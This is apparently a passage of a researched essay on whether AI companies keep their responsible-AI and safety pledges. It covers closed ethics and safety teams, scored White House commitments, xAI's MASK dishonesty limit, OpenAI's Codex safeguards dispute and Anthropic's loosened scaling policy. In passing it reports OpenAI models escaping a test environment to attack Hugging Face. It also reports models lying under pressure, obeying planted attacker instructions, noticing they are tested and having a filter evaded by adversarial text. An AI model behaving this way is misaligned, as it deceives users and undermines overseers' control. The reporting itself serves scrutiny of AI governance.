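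The second premise therefore fails for the banks and probably for the diversity programmes. Their commitments were getting plenty of attention, much of it hostile, and companies dropped them because keeping them was harming the companies. The premise could still be right about the first fall in ESG talk, in 2022. AI pledges would end as the banking alliance did only if somebody powerful punished companies for making them. In that case, a loss of public interest might help a pledge survive, because fewer politicians would gain anything by attacking it.

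## What the closing of AI ethics and safety teams shows

A company can let a pledge fade by removing the people who carry it out, even if the pledge's wording stays the same. Since 2022, several large technology companies have closed teams that worked on AI ethics or safety. These closures are the best-known evidence that companies are devoting fewer staff and less money to their responsible-AI commitments. The companies usually say the work continues elsewhere, which is sometimes true.

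### What a closure can mean

When a company closes a team, it can end the team's work, move it to product teams, or continue it under another name. Outsiders can look for four kinds of evidence to tell which happened.

| Evidence | The work ends | Product teams take it over | It continues under another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Staff leave or move to unrelated jobs | Staff stay, but may do the work only part-time | About as many people do it full-time |
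| Power to delay a launch | Nobody has it | Managers who want to launch have it | The new team has it, if the old one did |
| Reporting line | None | To the head of a product | To an executive of similar rank |
| Published output | Stops | Shrinks to notes on particular products | Continues at a similar rate |

The power to delay a launch matters most and is the hardest to see from outside. Suppose Norvane Mutual, the invented insurer, closes its two-person AI team and moves both people into the claims department. Norvane can truthfully say nobody lost a job. But the two now report to a manager whose bonus depends on clearing the claims backlog, so they will find it harder to delay a faulty software update.

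### Google, Meta, Twitter and Twitch

Google kept its ethical AI team but lost both of its leaders. In December 2020, it parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led the team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* says Google fired her over a paper critical of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google said she had resigned. In February 2021, it fired the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called breaches of its code of conduct, and other senior staff left in the furor. A list of Google's teams would not have shown these departures, though the remaining researchers had a new reason to be careful about what they published.

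Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers in September 2022. It told Fortune that most of them had moved to product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Meta also began to decentralise its separate Responsible AI unit in 2022, then split it up in November 2023 and sent most of the staff to the group building its generative AI products.

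Twitter is the clearest case of a company ending its work on AI ethics. Elon Musk eliminated its ethical AI team within a week of becoming chief executive in late 2022. The team had expected this and rushed to publish months of research first. Twitter gave Fortune no explanation because it no longer had an active press office. In March 2023, Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service, and did not immediately reply to questions.

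That month, the Financial Times reported that Google had also cut responsible-AI jobs, but did not say how many. A Google spokesperson told Bove that the claims were inaccurate and that the company was still investing in these teams.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's closure of its Ethics and Society team is the best documented of this period because someone gave Platformer a recording of a staff meeting. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. It helped product designers apply the company's principles, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote. A reorganisation in October 2022 left the team with about seven people, and most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft. The company eliminated the team in March 2023.

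At a meeting after the reorganisation, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move. He declined an employee's request to reconsider. He said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, but Microsoft closed it about five months later.

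Microsoft's public explanation was that it had spent years building responsible AI into its product teams and that more people were now accountable for the work. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and Platformer counted three groups at the company still working on AI risks.

Both accounts may be accurate. Microsoft kept the people who wrote its principles and closed the team that translated them into design decisions. A former employee recalled that colleagues would read the principles and say they didn't know how to apply them. If product teams did not learn to apply the principles themselves, the gap between policy and practice would have grown even as Microsoft hired more people.

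But the team had limited power even before it closed. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could closely imitate a living artist's work if the user typed the artist's name. The team suggested blocking such names and creating a marketplace for artists. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool to address the team's concerns. If the employees are right, Microsoft could already ignore the team's advice, so closing the team changed less than it appears.

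### General layoffs and job counts

The companies were cutting many other jobs too. Technology firms laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Bove. In early 2023, Microsoft laid off 10,000 people, less than 5% of its staff, including what was left of its Ethics and Society team.

The final closure doesn't prove that Microsoft singled out ethics. Spread evenly, a 5% cut would have removed one or two people from a team of 30, but companies don't spread cuts evenly, and any large round of layoffs eliminates some small teams entirely. The reorganisation of October 2022 is better evidence, because it came three months before Microsoft announced the 10,000 layoffs and Montgomery attributed it to the rush to release products. Similarly, Meta closed Responsible Innovation two months before it cut 13% of its workforce. Twitter laid off about half its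 staff, so the loss of one more team would not be remarkable by itself, but the team's members knew beforehand that Musk meant to close it.

Most of Microsoft's AI ethics staff worked outside this team, so its closure alone doesn't show how committed the company was. A spokesperson told Bove that "hundreds" of employees were working on AI ethics. Two months after the closure, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put the number at nearly 350, of whom 129 did this work full-time. The full-time group alone was more than four times the size of Ethics and Society at its peak.

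Job counts can mislead as well. About 220 of the 350 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft had other duties, and an outsider can't tell how much of their time went to responsible AI. A count of responsible-AI and AI-governance jobs across the economy would have the same problem. It could also rise because banks and hospitals were hiring people to comply with new laws, while frontier developers employed fewer people to study the dangers of their models. We would need separate figures for developers and for the companies that use their products, and for compliance and research, to learn anything about pledges from such a count.

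### How ethics staff work inside companies

Moving ethics staff into product teams is a retreat only if they can do less there than before. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what such staff can do. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, which gave the researchers some idea of how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

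Most ethics workers found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but lacked authority themselves. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders had little reason to support anyone who might delay a launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

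Companies also judged their staff by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics workers struggled to produce comparable ones. When ethics workers gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers wanted to know what score to aim for, 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. One intern's job was to show that a platform's harms would cost it more than preventing them would, but the intern never saw evidence strong enough to persuade the company.

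Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to get results by persuasion. One of them rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach can work, but it depends on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations disrupt. The intern's team had three bosses in three months. Relying on persuasion also puts individuals at risk. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection. When someone like that leaves, the work may stop even if the company has not closed a team.

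These findings give some support to Microsoft and Meta for moving ethics staff into product teams. Interviewees reported good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, and staff who work in a product team are more likely to hear about a project that early. But the move wouldn't give ethics staff any more authority, and it could leave them reporting to the managers they need to challenge. The interviewees wanted leaders to make early reviews compulsory and to let ethics staff require changes before a launch. A company could do both with either a central team or a dispersed one.

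We can't tell from the interviews how common these problems are. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been more frustrated than most. But the researchers cite a survey with a similar finding, in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. In a later policy brief, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), the same researchers argue that regulation could give leaders a reason to put ethics first and protect the staff who raise problems.

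### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than humans. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. This promise was more measurable than most. Researchers need computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips, to run large experiments.

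OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, days after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Their work was to become part of OpenAI's broader research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) describes.

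Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of the six said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had promised the effort 20 units over four years. Spread evenly, that was five units a year, or about four by the time the team closed in May 2024. But OpenAI could also have planned to give very little for three years and almost everything in the fourth. In that case, it had not yet broken its promise when the team closed, though to keep it, OpenAI would have had to give most of the 20 units to somebody else.

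The promise would also have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it covered a share of the computing power the company had in July 2023, not what it bought later. If the total had risen to 400 units, the promised 20 would have been 5% of it.

Five of the six anonymous sources said that shortages of computing power worsened after November 2023, when the board briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman with Sutskever's support. The sixth said that the team had been short of it from the beginning. All six agreed that OpenAI never came near the promised amount, so this looks more like decoupling than fading, much like the incentive plans that companies announced and never used.

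Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They stressed testing models in development more than theories about controlling future ones. In August 2024, Altman said the 20% was for safety efforts across the whole company. The original promise was for research on systems that did not yet exist. Altman's version is looser, since routine tests on the next product could count towards it.

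Reassigning a team preserves its expertise only if its members stay. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Fortune, August 2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, had left. After departures on that scale, it is unlikely that the work simply continued elsewhere in the company.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

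OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team. Members could look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the same work, and left, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Letting members look for other jobs is weak evidence that a company is continuing a team's work. Elon Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and the jury sided with OpenAI. But OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict gives little reason to doubt Campbell's account.

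In February 2026, OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team and moved all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called this a "routine reorganisation". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) says the team's purpose was to keep models safe and in line with human values. Platformer, which broke the story, says it was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. If Platformer is right, we can learn little about safety research from the team's closure. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, to study how AI would affect the world. He announced his departure in July, and OpenAI had not named a successor, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

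The Preparedness team is more directly connected to OpenAI's written pledges. It assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI shut the team at the end of July 2026 and described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

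The two sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff in existing teams now have separate responsibility for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says that these leaders and another for self-improving AI all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree mostly about whether several specialists with the same boss are still a team.

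Judging by headcount and reporting line, this looks more like a reorganization of the work than an end to it. But the head of safety's position had changed a few weeks earlier. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Glaese can settle disputes between safety staff and researchers quickly, but she also has an interest in research moving fast, which could make it harder for safety staff to delay a model.

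Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks. This matters because some risks involve more than one specialty. Weeks before the reported closure, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cybersecurity specialist would study how the models broke in, but someone also has to study why they tried to. Jain could bring these questions together, and outsiders could look for signs of that in the risk assessments OpenAI publishes with new models.

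More safety and ethics staff have left since then. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, quit in August, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. In October the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

However, OpenAI has strengthened safety expertise at board level. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and helped to found the field. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay the release of a model, a power that none of the closed teams is known to have had. But its members don't test models themselves, so they depend on the company's staff to tell them when a delay is necessary.

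## How well companies keep the AI pledges they still make

Six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told a reporter that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Most AI pledges have no such inside sources, so researchers have to work from what companies publish. The eight commitments that companies made to the White House are the best place to start, because sixteen companies signed nearly the same text.

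### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on a passage of the White House text. They gave a company one point for an item if they found documents it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the item describes, and no point otherwise. Two researchers scored all 480 company-item pairs separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

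The promise to empower trust and safety teams is a typical item. To get the point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they built trust and safety checks into their preparations for model launches and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

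The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 items), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than scores did across companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
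| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study reports two average scores for model weights because it scores one company, Palantir, in two ways. In the abstract, the average is 17%, and Palantir is among eleven companies with zero. In the detailed results, Palantir gets full marks because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies with zero.

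The high score for marking AI-made content has a similar explanation. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites marking such content as the commitment companies kept best. It still ranks first among only the eight companies that make such content, but their average score was 84%.

### Why the scores can mislead

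A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason to withhold some security details, because a detailed account of how they guard their model weights would help thieves. OpenAI's zero for trust and safety is probably too harsh, because its board committee can delay the release of a model.

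Other scores are too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for a constructive step even if they also did something that undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also ignored leaks and press reports, so OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research on the basis of its safety framework, even though it closed its Superalignment team the same year.

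The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. The companies were already red-teaming their models, as Slaughter and May noted, so a company could earn some of its points by continuing what it already did. We would need scores from before the companies signed to measure an effect.

The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, a gap similar to the one between early and late adopters of executive incentive plans. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Membership earned a company up to two points for sharing information, but that explains at most 7 of the 33 or 34 percentage points of difference. The companies that build the most capable models seem to have done more, or at least published more, than the rest.

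### Promises to publish a safety framework

In the Seoul commitments, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, a promise that is much easier to check. The number of signatories later grew from sixteen to twenty. Late in 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

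Forty per cent is a high failure rate for a promise that required little more than publishing a document. Some of the companies that did publish one missed the deadline, or met it with very little content. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version six months later. These details come from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

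It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework than whether it has one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and the scores were low. They suggest that low scores may be natural for a young field. But they also found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 show how much the wording matters.

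### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI set a limit that anyone could check. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test of 1,000 questions. The tester puts a question to the model in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, then asks separately what it believes. An answer counts as dishonest if the model's stated belief is consistent and the answer contradicts it.

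The table gives the rates that xAI has published in its model cards, the reports that accompany new models.

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |

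Grok Code Fast 1 was far over the limit, and xAI published its model card six days after the framework. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI argued that the result was no serious concern because the model was for coding and few people were likely to use it as a general assistant. The card doesn't mention the limit. The framework makes no exception for coding models, and xAI accepts elsewhere in the card that people can use this one for general chat. Gallagher adds that coding models arguably pose a greater risk of escaping human control because they carry out tasks by themselves.

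Grok 4 Fast was over the limit when users switched off its reasoning. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI advised developers who need truthful answers to keep reasoning on and to add an instruction to be truthful. Even with that instruction, the rate without reasoning was 54%. According to the framework, xAI uses the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users. But the card shows that xAI deployed Grok 4 Fast with a system prompt that had no such explicit instruction.

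On any ordinary reading, xAI violated its own framework with both models. The framework describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize", so a lawyer might argue that the limit is optional, but an optional limit isn't a condition of deployment.

Grok 4.1 barely stayed within the limit. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample, chance alone could move a score of 49% by about three points either way. Grok 4.20 did much better, which xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) tentatively attributes to its improved ability to follow instructions. xAI did not explain how it had modified the test. It also reported no result for the version of Grok 4.20 in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interferes with the copies' instructions.

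xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote in December to comply with a California law, still included the limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits it and contains no numerical threshold for any risk.

xAI had another limit during this period. Its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted knowledge about biology and chemistry. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter that screens these requests missed 3% of those about biology, comfortably within the limit. When testers added text designed to trick the system, it missed 20%. The model might have refused some of those requests itself, and the framework didn't specify whether such attacks counted, so we can't tell whether xAI kept this promise.

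Even if xAI had kept every model under 50% on MASK, the public might not have been much safer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the test has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong aims. If so, a company could meet the limit without achieving the limit's purpose, a problem known as means–ends decoupling.

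### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's dispute concerned which safeguards its framework required. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that, under the framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting in ways its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

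OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

At best, OpenAI read its promise narrowly. On its reading, the safeguards apply only to models capable of long-range autonomy, but OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability, so it can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was exempt. A cautious company would have applied the safeguards until it could. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models later in 2026 showed why these safeguards matter for a model that can hack.

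OpenAI published the "High" rating even though it brought extra obligations and exposed the company to this criticism. A company that wanted to avoid both might have been tempted to rate the model lower.

### Google's Deep Think

Google promised in its safety framework to re-evaluate a model after an update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

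The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean people used the new model for seven days before Google announced it.

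Google's first answer is unconvincing even if Deep Think did run on the old model. The promise covers updates that improve performance, whatever the underlying model, and a rise in score from 31% to 85% is hard to call immaterial. Google could still argue that solving abstract puzzles has little to do with the dangerous abilities its framework covers. The second answer matters more, because Google may have kept its promise if it carried out new evaluations before the launch. The passage that Gallagher quotes requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. The text was therefore too vague for outsiders to establish whether Google broke it.

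Gallagher's group looks for violations, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often companies break their promises. Companies that promise less also look better in them. We know that xAI exceeded its limit only because it named a test and a number and then published the results. Google made a looser promise and faced a weaker accusation.

xAI first broke its promise within a week of making it, too soon for loss of interest to be the explanation. The breach looks more like decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, as with the unused incentive plans.

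### Companies that mainly use AI

Most companies that have made responsible-AI pledges are banks, retailers and manufacturers that use AI but don't build advanced models. They are the closest match to the companies that signed ESG pledges. Few of them promise anything as specific as xAI's limit, so researchers mostly count the policies and procedures they disclose.

Fowler describes Thomson Reuters Foundation data on 1,000 companies in 13 sectors, which show that far more companies have AI principles than procedures. The last column of the table converts her percentages into approximate numbers of companies.

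| What the company disclosed | Share of those with an AI strategy | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 100% | 480 |
| Oversight by managers | 76% | 365 |
| Principles such as ethical or trustworthy AI | 71% | 341 |
| That employees could read the AI policy or had to acknowledge it | 41% | 197 |
| An adequate assessment of wider effects on society | 32% | 154 |

About a third of all the companies disclosed ethical principles for AI, but only a fifth disclosed that they had shared the policy with their staff. Just 3% disclosed that they consider environmental effects, such as energy use, when deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Banks, communications firms and technology companies were more likely to have responsible-AI teams than energy and materials companies.

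Fowler treats these gaps as failures of practice, and some probably are. But a company may train all its staff on AI without mentioning it in public. For *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG*, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 28 listed companies. Roughly three-quarters of their responsible-AI policies were unpublished, which suggests that outsiders can miss much of what companies do.

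The interviews don't show whether companies followed the policies they kept private. A private policy is also easier to drop, because nobody outside the company will notice. Customers of Norvane Mutual, the invented insurer that promised human review of rejected claims, can compare this year's website with last year's. If the promise had appeared only in a staff handbook, Norvane could have deleted it without customers knowing.

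The Foundation's figures cover a single point in time, so they can't show decline. Fowler gives one comparison over time, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed a material risk from AI, meaning one serious enough to matter to investors, rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

On this measure, companies warned investors about AI's dangers much more in 2025 than in 2023. They have a legal reason to give such warnings, as they do with sustainability risks, but a warning doesn't commit them to reducing the risk. A bank can tell shareholders that its lending software might discriminate without promising to check the software. Such disclosures could therefore keep rising while companies cut the staff and procedures behind their AI principles.

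### Why AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Companies set climate targets for 2020 and reported their emissions in the same unit, so Jiang and colleagues could estimate how many missed their targets. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, and scientists can convert amounts of other greenhouse gases into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide. A company can estimate much of its total from fuel and electricity bills. Companies still argue about which emissions to count, but they can add up the ones they include.

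The harms that responsible-AI pledges cover, such as biased loan decisions, leaked medical records and help with building weapons, have no accepted common unit of measurement. The harm also depends on how people use a system. A language model that makes occasional mistakes may do little damage when it drafts advertisements but a great deal when it summarises patients' records. It is also hard to judge frontier safety frameworks by the catastrophes they are meant to prevent, because until one happens, careful and reckless developers will both report none.

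Developers do publish test scores, but some can rise while others fall. These are xAI's results for two successive models. The Grok 4.1 scores are for the version that reasons before it answers.

| Share of tests in which the model... | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| lied under pressure | 49% | 27% (modified test) |
| changed its answer after a misleading hint | 19% | 4% |
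| carried out a malicious task as an agent | 14% | 30% |
| obeyed instructions an attacker had planted | 5% | 33% |

The newer model did better on the first two tests and worse on the last two. Reasonable people will disagree about whether it was safer overall, because that depends on how much weight they give each test. A company that wants to look good can emphasise the scores that improved.

The tests also change. xAI modified MASK in April 2026, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a version called "MASK-Rectified". xAI corrected the MASK result in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's original date, according to the changelog. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that an error had limited an earlier safety test to questions in English. xAI was right to correct its mistakes, but changes in the published scores over time may reflect changes in the tests as well as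 in the models.

Unlike a boiler under inspection, some models may even behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested, as xAI acknowledges in its frameworks. In its audits of Grok 4.20, the model about 9% of the time stated that it might be in a test, and xAI could not rule out that the model had noticed more often.

### What this means for detecting decline

Without a common unit of measurement, outsiders will find it much easier to see fading in what companies say and write than in what they do. Anyone with an old copy of a company's website can prove that it deleted an AI principle, but there may be no public trace if its engineers halve the time they spend testing each model for bias. A future study might therefore find that AI pledges had faded mostly in talk and text only because it could observe those more easily. It might also find no decline in practice and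 wrongly conclude that there had been none.

Companies can also change what they report, whether or not they mean to hide anything. Suppose Norvane discloses in 2026 that it rejects women's claims four percentage points more often than men's. In 2028 it stops publishing that gap and reports instead that customers overturned only 6% of its rejections on appeal. Both figures are about fairness, but the second doesn't show whether the gap grew. Companies can drop climate targets in the same way, but researchers can often use a company's reported emissions to check whether it met the old target. Norvane's customers have no equivalent figure for checking the gap.

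Researchers can still detect some kinds of decline if they choose narrow measures and keep them fixed. They could run the same version of a test on each new model themselves, or record how long each developer takes to publish a safety report. Such a record would include Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, according to Fortune (2025). The model card followed in August. These measures cover only part of what companies promised, but a change in the results would be evidence of a change in the companies' models or reporting.

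Another team could also repeat the White House study by applying the same 30 questions to later documents, because Wang and colleagues published the score and the evidence for every company and item. If a company's score fell, researchers could then check whether it had stopped doing the work or only stopped publishing evidence of it. Anthropic has made such checks easier with a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what it has done about it. Anyone who saves a copy each year can see which entries disappear.

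## AI safety pledges withdrawn or loosened

Some developers have rewritten or deleted their safety pledges rather than keep them and fall short. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case. It published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In February 2026 it removed the policy's central promise and explained why at length.

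### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3, for instance, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Scaling here means training more capable models.

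The promise had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, compares the versions. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

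In May 2025, shortly before activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the security they require against theft of model weights. This security no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" in its public log of the policy's versions.

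### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if its safeguards aren't ready | No general promise to pause |
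| Security against state-backed hackers | Anthropic's own requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force since May 2025 | Kept |
| Future safety work | Higher ASLs, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Reports on risk | Mostly about individual models | A Risk Report on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |
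| Outside review of those reports | None required | Required if a model is highly capable and Anthropic withholds important evidence from the public |

Anthropic kept the officer who oversees the policy, the anonymous channel for staff complaints and a roughly yearly outside check that it follows its own procedures. It also now requires both its board and the trust that helps oversee the company to approve any report in which it justifies a risky model largely by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous.

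### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, which depend on its competitors. Both situations involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If competitors are at this level and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

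Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and four competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and three of the competitors have convincing safety arguments. Anthropic doesn't have to delay, because it has no clear lead and the fourth competitor isn't careful. Anthropic would also lose most by stopping in this kind of race. Even where a promise might apply, Anthropic itself judges the evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often have too little information.

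Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, expects these promises to do little good or harm. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

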